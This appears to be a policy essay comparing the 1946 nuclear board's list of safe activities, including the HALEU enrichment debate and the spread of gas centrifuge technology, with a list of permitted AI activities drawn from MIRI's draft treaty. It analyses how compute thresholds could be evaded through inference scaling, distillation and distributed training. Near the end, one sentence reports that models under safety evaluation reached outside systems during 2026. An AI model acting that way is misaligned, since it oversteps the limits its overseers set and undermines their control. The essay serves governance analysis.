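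The cap soon disappeared. Hafstad had assumed that most foreign customers would want very low-power reactors, but many bought more powerful ones, and the fuel for a single reactor of a popular type could approach a country's whole allowance. In 1958 the United States also dropped the enrichment limit and began to export weapons-grade uranium as reactor fuel. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025), the United States and the Soviet Union sent such reactors to about forty countries without nuclear weapons, partly to strengthen alliances.

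India's test led governments to revive the 20 percent limit for new reactor exports, and in 1978 the United States started a programme to develop fuels that would allow research reactors to stop using highly enriched uranium. The International Atomic Energy Agency also uses 20 percent as the boundary between low-enriched and highly enriched uranium, and treats anything below it as needing further processing before it can be used in a weapon. Brown and Glaser note that this does not quite agree with Hafstad's analysis, which accepted fuel just below 20 percent only in limited amounts. Governments did not revive his limit on amounts.

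For decades this made little difference to power stations, because most use fuel enriched to less than 5 percent. Then developers of new, often smaller reactors began planning to use high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which contains between 10 and 20 percent uranium-235. In June 2024 Scott Kemp, Edwin Lyman and three colleagues argued in the journal *Science* that HALEU could be used in a practical weapon and that governments had not carefully considered the risk. The Union of Concerned Scientists, where Lyman works, reports that the US government had set aside $2.7 billion to support production of enriched uranium, including HALEU, and that many planned reactors would use fuel just below the 20 percent limit. Kemp and his colleagues proposed a ceiling of 10 to 12 percent for power reactors.

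Cosgrove and Read (2024), in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, found the case Kemp's group made for a lower ceiling unconvincing in several respects. They want regulators to weigh the risk against the fuel's benefits, and they accuse the group of almost completely dismissing the harm a lower ceiling would do to nuclear technology. The American Nuclear Society (2024), a professional body with more than 10,000 members, also sent *Science* an open letter about its concerns.

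Jill Hruby, who then led the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, responded more cautiously in January 2025. She said she was finalising plans to commission a study from the National Academies, the main scientific advisory body to the US government, and named reactor type, enrichment, quantity and the form of the fuel as important factors. IPFM, whose co-founder Frank von Hippel was one of Kemp's co-authors, expected the study to go ahead but was unsure how the next administration would treat the issue. The argument continued in December 2025, when *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) discussed a recent article by Lyman on the subject.

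The long life of the 20 percent figure is therefore poor evidence that a numerical boundary can stay accurate for seventy years. Governments suspended the limit for part of that time and then restored it without the condition that had justified it. The physics behind Hafstad's concern did not change, but reactor designers found a use for large amounts of material that he had considered acceptable only in small amounts. If Kemp and his colleagues are right, the rule has had a gap since the cap disappeared, and new reactor designs are now making that gap important. The line may still be in a reasonable place if Cosgrove and Read are right, but as a compromise between risk and usefulness, which is an easier test than the one the board set in 1946.

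### Tracers

The entry for radioactive tracers has held up best. The later disputes over denaturing, plutonium and enrichment give no safety reason to limit the use of tracers. Following a trace of radioactive material through a patient's body does not help a doctor make a bomb. Advances in weapon design or enrichment don't change this, because the tracer still isn't fissile and the doctor has no uranium to enrich.

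The entry also lasted because the board worded it narrowly. It covered the use of tracers but not the equipment that makes them, which is often a reactor. According to IPFM, the research reactors that the United States exported in the 1950s made short-lived isotopes for tracing biological molecules, among other products. Some of those reactors later ran on weapons-grade fuel. If the board had listed "the production and use of tracers" as one safe activity, a harmless medical technique could have been used to justify exporting that fuel.

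## The gas centrifuge and the spread of uranium enrichment

The 1946 board classed enrichment as dangerous "by any methods now known to us", and the gas centrifuge was one of those methods. American physicists had tried it during the war and given it up. When the centrifuge returned in the late 1950s, enrichment was already on the dangerous side of the list, so the list didn't have to change. But a state could now enrich uranium in an ordinary building instead of a giant plant, so denatured uranium offered less protection.

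### How a centrifuge works and why it is hard to find

A gas centrifuge is a hollow cylinder that spins very fast around its long axis. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) explains that the spin pushes the heavier molecules of a uranium gas towards the wall a little more strongly than the lighter ones, which partly separates the two isotopes. *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (National Security Archive, 2012) compares this to separating cream from milk. A single machine enriches the gas only slightly, so engineers connect many of them in a cascade, in which each stage passes its enriched gas to the next. A gaseous diffusion plant also works in stages, but each stage separates the isotopes far less, so the plant needs many more stages, with large compressors to push the gas through.

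*Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) quotes R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a former State Department adviser, on the difference between diffusion and centrifuge plants. The wartime diffusion plant at Oak Ridge employed about 12,000 people at its peak, covered 44 acres under one roof and by 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that enriched enough uranium for one bomb a year. It would fit in a high-school cafeteria and run on one diesel generator. Kemp thought such a plant might cost as little as $20 million in 2014.

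The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the government built Oak Ridge to supply a whole weapons programme rather than one bomb a year. But the gap is still large for the same floor space. According to Wood and colleagues, a centrifuge plant uses about 160 watts per square metre, roughly as much as a canteen, while the old diffusion plants used 10,000. A centrifuge plant therefore doesn't stand out by its heat, and it can look like any other industrial building. It also leaks so little gas that inspectors cannot detect the gas from more than a few kilometres away, so they already have to know where to look. Burr (2015) recounts in *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* that A. E. Cameron, a chemist at Oak Ridge, judged in 1961 that the chances of finding a plant its builders meant to hide were "very poor".

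### From Virginia to the Soviet Union and back

Two British scientists suggested separating isotopes by centrifuge in 1919. Jesse Beams, a physicist at the University of Virginia, first did so with chlorine in 1934 or 1935; *The American Gas Centrifuge* (Waters, 2003) gives both years. The Manhattan Project supported his work on uranium. One wartime machine ran for 93 days, but a longer machine failed, and General Groves and his advisers doubted that centrifuges could run for long without breaking down. They preferred gaseous diffusion, which was very expensive but more certain to work. The Nuclear Museum reports that the Army dropped its support for centrifuges in January 1944. When the board wrote its list two years later, physicists knew the method worked in principle, but engineers couldn't yet make it reliable.

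The Soviet Union put captured German and Austrian scientists to work on gas centrifuges, among them Max Steenbeck and Gernot Zippe. They made slow progress at first. A prisoner who later returned to Germany told American intelligence that one of the group had not expected anyone ever to use centrifuges on an industrial scale. But between 1946 and 1954 the group developed a short, reliable machine that was much simpler than the American designs. The Soviet authorities released Zippe in 1956. Early in 1957 he briefed the US Atomic Energy Commission in Washington, and from 1958 to 1960 he repeated his Soviet work at the University of Virginia. *Gas Centrifuge Method of Isotope Separation* (1960), a secret commission staff paper, puts the commission's total spending on the Virginia project at $108,000 and calls the simplicity of the machines impressive.

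Kemp (2009) points out in *Gas Centrifuge Theory and Development* that the United States had led the field before the war but then decided that centrifuges could not compete with its existing plants. A committee recommended an orderly development programme in November 1954, but the commission never carried it out because it foresaw no need for another enrichment plant, its estimates made centrifuges look uneconomic, and its budget was tight. The Germans and the Dutch had more reason to persist because they were considering much smaller plants than the Americans, and the centrifuge had a better chance of competing at that size.

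American officials knew how a centrifuge worked, but they learned only from a released prisoner that somebody had made it practical. The 1946 board had wanted its agency to do research partly to prevent others from overtaking it in this way.

### The estimates of 1960 and 1964

In February 1960 Union Carbide, the company that ran Oak Ridge for the commission, finished a secret study of how the centrifuge might help countries that wanted a bomb. The company concluded that building a small clandestine plant, with enough output for a few weapons, would "not be too difficult". According to the National Security Archive, it estimated that a small plant would need about four megawatts of power, compared with hundreds or perhaps thousands for gaseous diffusion.

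Relying on a second study, by General Electric, the commission's staff wrote in April that some 20 to 30 countries had the skills to design and build a centrifuge plant, apart from preparing the uranium gas. In a memorandum to the State Department that February, a commission official had written that a plant might soon be within the reach of that many countries if development went well and the technology stayed unclassified. An annex to the staff paper names only about a dozen countries, as representative examples of those that could build one. The larger number is an estimate of how many countries had the necessary engineering skills, not of how many were close to having a plant.

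The staff also compared the centrifuge with the other way to make a bomb, producing plutonium in a reactor. They expected the two to take almost the same time (49 months for the centrifuge and 51 for the reactor) and to cost about $39 million each. The centrifuge needed half as many people and a quarter as much natural uranium, but the reactor had already been shown to work. The staff considered the centrifuge slightly more attractive overall and easier to hide. Since it was hardly cheaper or quicker than the reactor, its main danger in 1960 was that it could be concealed.

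There was still serious doubt about whether centrifuges would work when connected in a cascade. Union Carbide noted in its study that there was no sign of anybody having successfully run even two together. Waters describes a wartime test with two, so this was not quite right, but a plant would need far more. Later that year the commission paid the company to find out whether a cascade would work. Within 15 months, a team of at most 15 people had learned to make all the parts and had run a cascade at 80 percent efficiency. This showed that a cascade could work, but not that 15 people could supply a weapons programme. The team worked for a company that already ran an enrichment plant, drew on Zippe's design, and was not trying to build even a pilot plant.

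When Union Carbide revised the estimates in 1964, most became longer despite this success. The figures below, which the National Security Archive published, are the years a country would need before it could produce weapons uranium or a first weapon.

| Type of country | 1960 estimate | 1964 estimate, with knowledge of American work | 1964 estimate, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial, such as West Germany or Sweden | 5 | 5 | 8 |
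| Intermediate, such as Brazil or Israel | 6.5 | 7 | 9 |
| Non-industrial, such as Egypt | 8, with help from an industrial country | 9, with foreign advisers and imported equipment | Not possible alone |

Levin, Powers and Von Halle (1964) explain in *Nth Power Evaluation* that the shorter times assume a country knows the details of a particular centrifuge and only has to learn to make it, connect many of them and build the plant. The longer times assume that it lacks those details and must first develop its own machine. For countries that had the knowledge, the estimates hardly changed between 1960 and 1964. The difference between the last two columns is therefore an official estimate of how long secrecy could delay a country, which is two or three years for countries able to do the work themselves.

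A single company made these forecasts, and two of the three analysts had also written the 1960 study, so the second set is not an independent check on the first. The analysts expected the smaller plant to cover at most three-quarters of an acre and thought it should be easy to hide, except in countries with so little industry that a three-storey building would attract attention. They put the investment for one type of centrifuge at about $43.5 million, a heavy burden for a poor country, but thought better machines might cut the costs by as much as 75 percent.

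### The secrecy agreement of 1960

The United States tried to stop the spread of centrifuges before it understood how much they could do. In 1954 Brazil secretly sent three chemists to West Germany to study the centrifuge method and asked to buy three small machines from a German firm. The Allied authorities, who still controlled such exports, refused at American urging. Brazil got its centrifuges a few years later, once West Germany could decide for itself. By 1960 an American official was dismissing the machines as slightly obsolete.

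That year Secretary of State Christian Herter and the commission's chairman, John McCone, set out to bring all new centrifuge research in allied countries under secrecy and export controls. McCone doubted from the start that these measures would work for long, telling Herter they could "hold the line" only "for a while". In a closed briefing to Congress, he said that any advanced industrial country, such as Switzerland, could develop centrifuges if it chose, and joked that a group of Chicago gangsters might get the technology. He still thought secrecy was "worth trying".

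American officials visited Bonn, The Hague and London in July. The West Germans, who had promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, worried that secret research would look like a weapons programme. Jacob Kistemaker, who led the Dutch work, warned that the Germans had already published a great deal, including data on cascades. But they had not published the practical know-how, which he thought might be the key to keeping control. The officials could not take back what was in print, so they concentrated on future improvements.

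The secrecy campaign soon drew attention to the centrifuge. A trade newsletter reported the confidential talks, and on 11 October the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* ran front-page stories about a cheaper way to make atomic bombs. West Germany classified its work anyway, and the Dutch followed early in 1961. Officials later called the arrangement between these two countries, Britain and the United States a gentlemen's agreement.

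The United States tightly restricted domestic access to centrifuge information. Burr reports that only about 600 people had received clearance for it by the end of 1966, compared with 20,000 for gaseous diffusion. A commission task force supported the restrictions around that time but could not rule out that a country might make significant progress from unclassified publications alone.

### From Urenco to Pakistan, Iran and Libya

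In March 1970 West Germany, the Netherlands and Britain signed the Treaty of Almelo, the basis for their joint development of centrifuges (Nuclear Engineering International, *Tracking the technology*). Their consortium, Urenco, enriched uranium for power stations on an industrial scale. Other producers also adopted the method because it was cheap. All four Russian enrichment plants began with gaseous diffusion but had changed to centrifuges by 2004 (Bukharin 2004). American officials had hoped to keep the technology secret, but it became the normal way to make reactor fuel, and Wood and colleagues considered it essentially impossible for the world to abandon.

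Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, was working for Urenco in the Netherlands when India exploded a nuclear device in 1974. He copied centrifuge designs and took them to Pakistan, where he used his European contacts to obtain equipment that also had civilian uses. Pakistan built a secret enrichment plant at Kahuta and made the material for its first bomb there. According to the National Security Archive, the United States and its allies made only a half-hearted attempt to stop this because they put Cold War concerns first.

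The 1964 analysts put Pakistan in their lowest class, among the countries that could not develop centrifuges alone. They thought these countries might succeed in about nine years with knowledge of an existing design, technical advisers and imported equipment. Khan stole the design, knew the technology from his job and bought much of the equipment abroad, so his success doesn't contradict the forecast. The secrecy agreement had lasted about 15 years before somebody inside the industry defeated it.

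Khan then became a supplier. Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that it had received its first centrifuge drawings and parts from abroad in 1987, and investigators later traced them to his network. Libya also bought from him but gave up its programme under British and American pressure, and most of the equipment went to the United States. According to Burr, the stolen technology also reached North Korea. Iraq refused Khan's offer because it feared a trap. Several German engineers helped it build a modified version of an old Urenco machine, which it tested just before the war of January 1991.

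Iran's experience supports what Cameron wrote about detection. Its programme had run largely in secret for more than 15 years when sources outside any government revealed it in August 2002. The delay shows how far a state could get with centrifuges before the IAEA had anything to inspect. It doesn't show that inspectors would have missed a large plant for 15 years, because Iran didn't have one for much of that time.

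### Did the technology have to leak?

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that most countries didn't need stolen secrets like Khan's to build centrifuges. He studied the history of some twenty national programmes, interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran, and examined what a basic centrifuge requires. He concluded that nearly all states could build the simple type developed in the 1960s without foreign help or export-controlled equipment.

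In his view, the cause was general industrial progress. In the 1950s, building a centrifuge required the best engineering and manufacturing tools available. The simple machine stayed the same, but factories everywhere acquired better tools for other reasons. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that the technological barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. Secrecy about centrifuges therefore could not have preserved the barrier indefinitely, because much of what weakened it had nothing to do with centrifuges.

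The historical record gives this argument considerable support. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that Kemp found 14 countries that had acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. Jenkins writes in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that 13 of the 20 states that built enrichment facilities did so without outside help. Kemp allows for exceptions, since a state must still be able to run a research programme. He thinks that Libya, and possibly Iraq, failed to get further because of their own politics and bureaucracy.

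Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, largely agrees with Kemp but stresses that he does not call controls worthless. They can force a state to develop its own machines and spend time on problems a supplier would already have solved, and they can keep it from building the most efficient designs. The 1964 estimates suggest that this might delay a state by a few years. Kemp's sample also unavoidably omits any governments that controls discouraged from starting a centrifuge programme, because it consists of countries that had one.

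Even the value of A. Q. Khan's help is in dispute. Feroz Hassan Khan, a historian of the Pakistani bomb, writes that it gave Iran a head start. Kemp thinks Iran could have made better progress with the simple Soviet machine than with the designs it bought. If Kemp is right, better security at Urenco would have delayed Pakistan somewhat but made less difference to Iran.

### A short step from fuel to weapons

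A state has nuclear latency when its civilian technology gives it the ability to build a weapon, but it has not built one. Centrifuges increase latency because the same plant can make reactor fuel or weapons uranium. Wood and colleagues calculate that a plant large enough to fuel one commercial power reactor could make the material for dozens of weapons a year. It could start within days, because each machine holds very little gas and the gas passes through relatively few stages. Converting an old diffusion plant to weapons production would have taken much longer.

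This is a problem for the IAEA, whose inspectors are supposed to detect misuse early enough for governments to respond. Mohamed ElBaradei, then its director general, said in October 2006 that conversion times were very short and spoke of "virtual nuclear weapon States". Sagan (2010), in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, quotes this remark and also quotes Greenpeace, which attributed to ElBaradei the claim that 35 to 40 countries could build a bomb within several months. The Greenpeace figure is a rough claim by a campaigning organisation, and a country can have nuclear technology without having a working enrichment plant. For states that do have one, the short conversion time follows from how centrifuges work.

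The 1946 division would have barred any nation from running an enrichment plant, so this kind of latency could not have arisen lawfully. The later rules allow national plants, so inspectors have to watch for a change of purpose that might take only days.

### What the centrifuge did to the 1946 list

The board's entry on enrichment remained correct, and its broad wording covered both centrifuges and another wartime method, which separates isotopes with magnets. In 1961 Cameron dismissed the magnetic method as too unattractive for making weapons material in quantity, but Iraq chose it for its bomb programme in the 1980s. A list that restricted only the processes experts considered practical would have left it out.

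But a correct entry is of limited use if nobody can detect violations. The board expected unauthorised work to serve as a warning sign, but a centrifuge plant in an ordinary building may give no warning. The entry on mining would still have helped. Levin and colleagues thought that adequate inspection would probably prevent secret enrichment in a country without its own uranium ore. This protection was still weaker than it would have been against a reactor programme, because the centrifuge needed only a quarter as much natural uranium.

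Progress in enrichment, a restricted activity, also made permitted activities that relied on denatured fuel more dangerous, although those activities had not changed. Denaturing offered protection only while other countries had reasonable assurance that nobody owned a plant to reverse it, and that assurance became much harder to give once a state could hide a centrifuge plant. Denatured fuel that is already partly enriched is also a better starting material for further enrichment than natural uranium.

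The centrifuge became feasible about eight to 16 years after the 1946 list, depending on the milestone used. The Soviet group had a working machine by 1954, eight years after the list. By 1960, after about 14 years, Zippe had repeated his work in Virginia and Union Carbide had judged a hidden plant practicable. A successful American cascade came only after about 16 years. The technology took longer to spread. Although West Germany was a leader by 1960, Khan's theft, which opened the method to a much poorer country, came almost 30 years after the list, and Iran received its first drawings after 41. Kemp dates the end of the technological barrier to the same period, the 1970s and 1980s.

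The 14 years also include a long period when the United States hardly worked on centrifuges. Better materials from missile programmes helped the later work, so a determined effort in 1946 might not have succeeded at once. But Zippe's project in Virginia cost very little, and the team that ran the first American cascade was tiny. The feasibility date could have come years earlier if a government without a diffusion plant had been looking for a smaller way to enrich uranium.

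## What a list of safe AI activities would contain and how its entries could fail

Nobody has adopted a list of safe AI activities, but a reader can assemble one from MIRI's draft treaty. The draft sorts activities involving training, computer chips and research into those it allows freely, those it allows under supervision, and those it bans.

The draft aims to prevent artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Barnett, who treats the draft as an example of a workable regime, counts more systems as dangerous. He includes any AI model that could cause catastrophic harm itself, substantially help to develop one that could, or be modified to do either. The 1946 test for danger was similarly broad. Readers who doubt that superintelligence is close can still use the list, because its entries could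 fail in much the same ways for a lesser danger, such as a model that breaks into computer networks.

### The entries and their numbers

| Activity | Free to everyone | Allowed under supervision | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Up to 10²² FLOP | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Above 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Further training of an existing model | Up to 10²² FLOP | 10²² to 10²³ FLOP | Above 10²³ FLOP |
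| Keeping AI chips together | Up to 16 H100-equivalents and 1,280 gigabytes of memory | Larger clusters in declared facilities | Larger clusters anywhere else |
| Running existing models | On small clusters | On larger clusters, where inspectors check that nobody is training | Nothing, as long as inspectors can check |
| Research | Specific applications, such as medical diagnosis | Restricted topics that officials class as controlled | Restricted topics that officials class as prohibited |

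An H100-equivalent is the computing speed of one Nvidia H100 chip. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. The restricted research topics are better methods for training general-purpose models, methods for training across scattered sites, and better AI chips or ways of making them.

MIRI describes the numbers as best guesses. It would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so it uses compute as a stand-in. The ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP is slightly below what developers used for models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10²⁴. MIRI sets a separate limit on further training because 50 to 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, many of them open-weight. Governments can't stop people from running a model they have downloaded, but they might stop them from changing it on a large scale.

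Other proposals also depend on controlling hardware. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, seven of which would send inspectors to the sites where the chips are.

The draft also lets a technical body make exceptions for larger training runs if they are for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology or other uses that its director considers safe. The same body could change the thresholds. The rest of this section examines a fixed list, which would have the entries in the table but nobody to adjust them.

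As in 1946, the safe entries depend on the dangerous ones. People may run existing models freely because the limits on training are supposed to keep those models weak, but the limits only do this as long as nobody finds much better methods.

### Running a model for longer

The draft defines a training run as a process that adjusts a model's parameters. Inference doesn't change them, so it never counts towards the thresholds.

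But more inference can make a model more capable. A model can reason at length before it answers, or make many attempts at the same problem, from which the user or another program picks the best. Developers can also put it inside a program, called scaffolding, that lets it use tools, keep notes and correct its mistakes. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, finds that the main compute thresholds governments have introduced don't account for any of this. In his hypothetical example, a capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass, but only 10²⁴ in a model that makes up the difference through inference. If the same factor of 100 held at lower levels of training compute, a model just under the monitoring threshold of 10²² could match one trained at the draft's ceiling.

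How much extra inference can add seems to depend on the technique, so a fixed list would have to allow for techniques that nobody has invented yet. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that many techniques then in use reached a plateau that no amount of extra inference could lift. It also reproduces a chart from the ARC Prize website that shows no plateau as compute rises by a factor of 10,000.

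Barnett's reply that dangerous amounts of inference may need a large, monitored cluster seems true only of some uses. By MIRI's figures, 16 H100s perform about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP a day in training. A model with 100 billion parameters takes about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. If the chips are a tenth as efficient when generating text, the cluster produces roughly 700 million tokens a day. If a normal answer takes 1,000 tokens and somebody uses 10,000 times as many on one hard problem, in parallel attempts, the total is 10 million tokens, or about 20 minutes on a cluster that nobody monitors. A hundred thousand such problems would occupy it for four years. Barnett's reply is therefore strong if somebody wants a large workforce of AI systems, but much weaker if the danger lies in the answer to a single question.

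Developers can also train a model to make better use of long inference. The model attempts many problems whose answers a program can check, and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This changes the parameters, so the limit on further training applies. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, according to MIRI. Under the draft, a developer could add 2.5 percent to that with supervision and 0.25 percent without it. Even these small shares leave room for a good deal of fine-tuning. The list would also have to state whether successive runs on the same model add up. Otherwise a developer could replace one run that needs approval with ten runs of 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, each allowed without supervision.

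As one repair, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests a lower threshold for models that have had this kind of training, for example 10²⁴ FLOP instead of the usual 10²⁶. MIRI's ceiling is already at 10²⁴, so the same hundredfold cut would lower it to 10²², where its monitoring begins.

### Learning from a stronger model

In distillation, a developer trains a small model, the student, on the output of a larger one, the teacher. This output provides worked examples, so the student does not have to learn everything from ordinary text.

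Suppose a teacher with 100 billion parameters writes 200 billion tokens. This takes about 4 × 10²² FLOP, all of it inference. A student with 8 billion parameters then trains on the text, which takes 6 × 8 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹¹, or 9.6 × 10²¹ FLOP. The student's training is just below the monitoring threshold, although the two steps together took about five times the threshold. The teacher's original training, which may have taken a hundred times as much compute as both steps combined, does not count either.

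A distilled student model will usually be weaker than its teacher. But MIRI chose a threshold of 10²² FLOP, which it considers tolerable because models trained with that much compute have so far seemed innocuous, and those models are a poor guide to a student with a much better teacher. The draft restricts supervised runs to a list of approved methods, and officials could leave distillation off it, but runs below 10²² FLOP don't have to follow the list.

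Barnett leaves distillation out of his account of how thresholds erode. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists it, along with fine-tuning and training spread over several sites, as ways developers could get around a compute threshold. It adds that the European Union, the United States and Britain have all relied on figures that developers report themselves, and that none has an independent technical means of checking them.

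### Many small clusters

A cluster of 16 H100s would need two years to reach the ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, which is one reason MIRI thinks such a cluster can go unmonitored. Twenty-four of these clusters working together with no loss of efficiency would need a month. At 2025 prices, their 384 chips would cost about $12 million.

Until recently, the connections between clusters were too slow to train one model across several of them. In ordinary training, the chips exchange updates after every batch of text, so they need very fast links. Newer methods let each cluster train its own copy of the model for many steps and combine the results occasionally, which a much slower connection can handle. Barnett reports that leading AI companies and smaller groups were still publishing research on such methods in 2026.

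To address this problem, the draft counts chips as one cluster if they work together over a network, wherever they are, or if the connection between their machines is faster than 25 gigabits per second. The memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes is also meant to prevent secret distributed training, because each site has to hold the model while it trains. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so 1,280 gigabytes would be enough for a model with 80 billion parameters. With 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer could train a model of that size on about 2 trillion tokens. The memory limit would therefore block the largest models but not a training run at the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling.

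Someone who linked clusters in several smaller buildings for one large training run would be breaking the rules, since the joint run is too large and the joint cluster is undeclared. But this would also show that the list had aged, not just that enforcement was bad, because the list depended on a large training run needing a large building. The gas centrifuge had the same effect on the 1946 entry for enrichment, which stayed correct while enrichment became easy to hide.

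Barnett considers several countermeasures to distributed runs. Governments could lower the permitted cluster size, though they would then have to track far more owners. Internet providers could look for the traffic these runs produce, but a competent group might disguise it. Intelligence agencies could also search for the runs directly.

### Models that anyone can download

Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run it. Barnett puts the size of the top open-weight models at about one terabyte. That is less than the 1,280 gigabytes of memory the draft allows in an unmonitored cluster, so the owner of such a cluster could probably run one without telling anybody. The fit is close because inference also needs some working memory, but developers can usually compress a model.

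The draft allows this on the premise that the models that existed when it was written are safe enough to run. The entry would fail if a developer released a dangerous model before the list came into force, or if somebody stole one. It could also fail if people learned to do more with an old model without changing its files. MIRI warns that a new prompting method, or way of wording instructions, might greatly improve an old model's performance on an important test.

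Reversing the mistake would be harder than under the 1946 plan, in which the agency would at least have owned the reactor fuel. Nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Even a developer that never released its model could not easily prove that it had deleted every copy, because ordinary training leaves copies on many chips. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

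### AI systems that do AI research

The draft restricts research into better training methods, and verification would rely partly on keeping track of people. MIRI estimates that about 5,000 researchers work at the top AI companies, few enough for governments to interview many of them about their work. That approach fails if AI systems can do the research, because running an existing model is permitted. Barnett thinks that restrictions aimed at human researchers would then be far less effective, and that such systems could make rapid progress in algorithms through inference alone.

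Whether the entry is sound therefore depends on how good the permitted models are at research. MIRI wrote that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem capable enough for running them to advance superintelligence substantially. It also cited independent experts whose median dates for the automation of AI research ranged from 2028 to 2033. Models have improved a great deal since then, and Barnett reported in 2026 that AI companies were racing to automate their research. A static list written in August 2025 would still treat running "existing models" as safe. That entry might hold for a while if it meant the models of that month, but if it meant whatever models exist at the time, it would now cover stronger systems that its writers had never assessed.

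An AI researcher still needs compute to test its ideas. Research is slower on a small cluster but still possible, since 16 H100s can complete a 10²² FLOP training run every week without approval. A method that works at that scale may not work at a larger one, so a hidden project would learn less from its experiments than a leading company does.

Supervising inference might close the gap, but inspectors would have to find out what a model is working on, which MIRI considers much harder than checking whether somebody is training a new one. Ansari examined twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference. The basic technology for fifteen was already in commercial use, but none was adequate against a technically capable state that runs the model itself. Fine-tuning can also remove the controls that a developer has built into a model.

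### Can any AI activity meet the 1946 standard?

Some finished AI models come close to passing the board's test for safety, which required that something be physically incapable of contributing to danger. For example, a small model that takes a chest X-ray and returns the probability of pneumonia cannot write a program or plan an attack, and it gives the same number however long it runs. Somebody could retrain it for another purpose, but would gain little over starting from scratch. In this respect it resembles a radioactive tracer. MIRI also calls image recognition and spellcheck obviously safe.

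Building a hospital's X-ray model is harder to classify. The training run is tiny, but the hospital could use the same chips to train something else. An AI entry would have to be as narrow as the nuclear entry for tracers, permitting the X-ray model without permitting a large cluster for anyone who claims to be building one.

The term "medical imaging" can also come to cover different kinds of systems. A hospital may adapt a large general-purpose model that reads both images and text instead of training a small one from scratch. The result is still a medical-imaging system, but it keeps many of the general-purpose model's other abilities. The draft's exception for medical technology could even allow training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, though only under supervision. On a static list, the stated purpose would be enough to qualify, as it might have been for India's CIRUS reactor.

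Two other applications that the draft leaves unrestricted show how much such an entry depends on which danger the draft was meant to prevent. A drug-discovery model is far from superintelligence, but Pilz and colleagues worry that similar biological tools could help somebody design a weapon. The draft also leaves research on AI for scientific discovery unrestricted if it does not advance general cognitive abilities. AI research is itself a science, so somebody has to decide in each case whether the work meets that condition.

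Interpretability research, which tries to work out how a model produces its output by examining its parameters and internal calculations, is a harder case. Many people would list it as safe because it might reveal that a model is deceptive or has a dangerous skill. But a researcher who discovers which parts of a model contribute most to its output may also have learned how to build a smaller model that does the same, which would fall under the restricted topic of reducing the compute that general-purpose models need. The discovery could be used this way whatever the researcher intended. A limit on quantity helped with tracers and small reactors, but it wouldn't help much here because one short paper can be enough to pass the idea on. Interpretability research therefore fails the 1946 test, even if it prevents more harm than it causes.

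Even safety testing, which the draft lists among its possible exceptions, is not inherently safe. During 2026, models under safety evaluation reached outside systems.

The board's standard is harder to meet in AI, where nobody knows of a physical minimum comparable to a bomb's need for uranium or plutonium. MIRI observes that people learn from far less data than current models do, which suggests that much more efficient methods are possible. Learning from less data does not necessarily take less compute, so this does not prove that a small cluster could train a dangerous model, but it makes it hard to claim that one physically could not.

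Only narrow, finished models clearly pass, and a list limited to them would be nearly useless. The drafters of an AI list would therefore have to compromise, as the board did with power reactors, and rely on a delay between the permitted activity and the danger.

### How much still depends on large clusters

Several of these routes are less alarming if they need a large cluster, which is hard to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Below that size, the smaller a data centre is, the more it looks like an ordinary building.

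New chips are easier to control. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that governments could track new chips from the factory onwards, and would then need to search for hidden chips only when the agreement starts. AI chips typically last only a few years, so a hidden stock would shrink if nobody could replenish it.

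That first search might still miss many chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, had located the facilities housing 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, although it had looked only for large sites. It could name the companies that owned 15.7 million of the chips. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners.

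The draft's ceiling is also low enough for a fairly small cluster to reach. In an appendix, MIRI calculates how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach it and suggests by when governments should have them registered.

| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 11.7 | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 | Day 100 |
| 16 | 731 | Year 2 |

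For every cluster size in the table, the authorities would register the cluster shortly before it could finish a forbidden run. The schedule works only as long as a dangerous model needs 10²⁴ FLOP. If better methods halved that amount, a cluster of 1,000 chips could train one in about six days, four days before the authorities had to register it. MIRI is unsure whether governments could find clusters of 1,000 chips, and it expects clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

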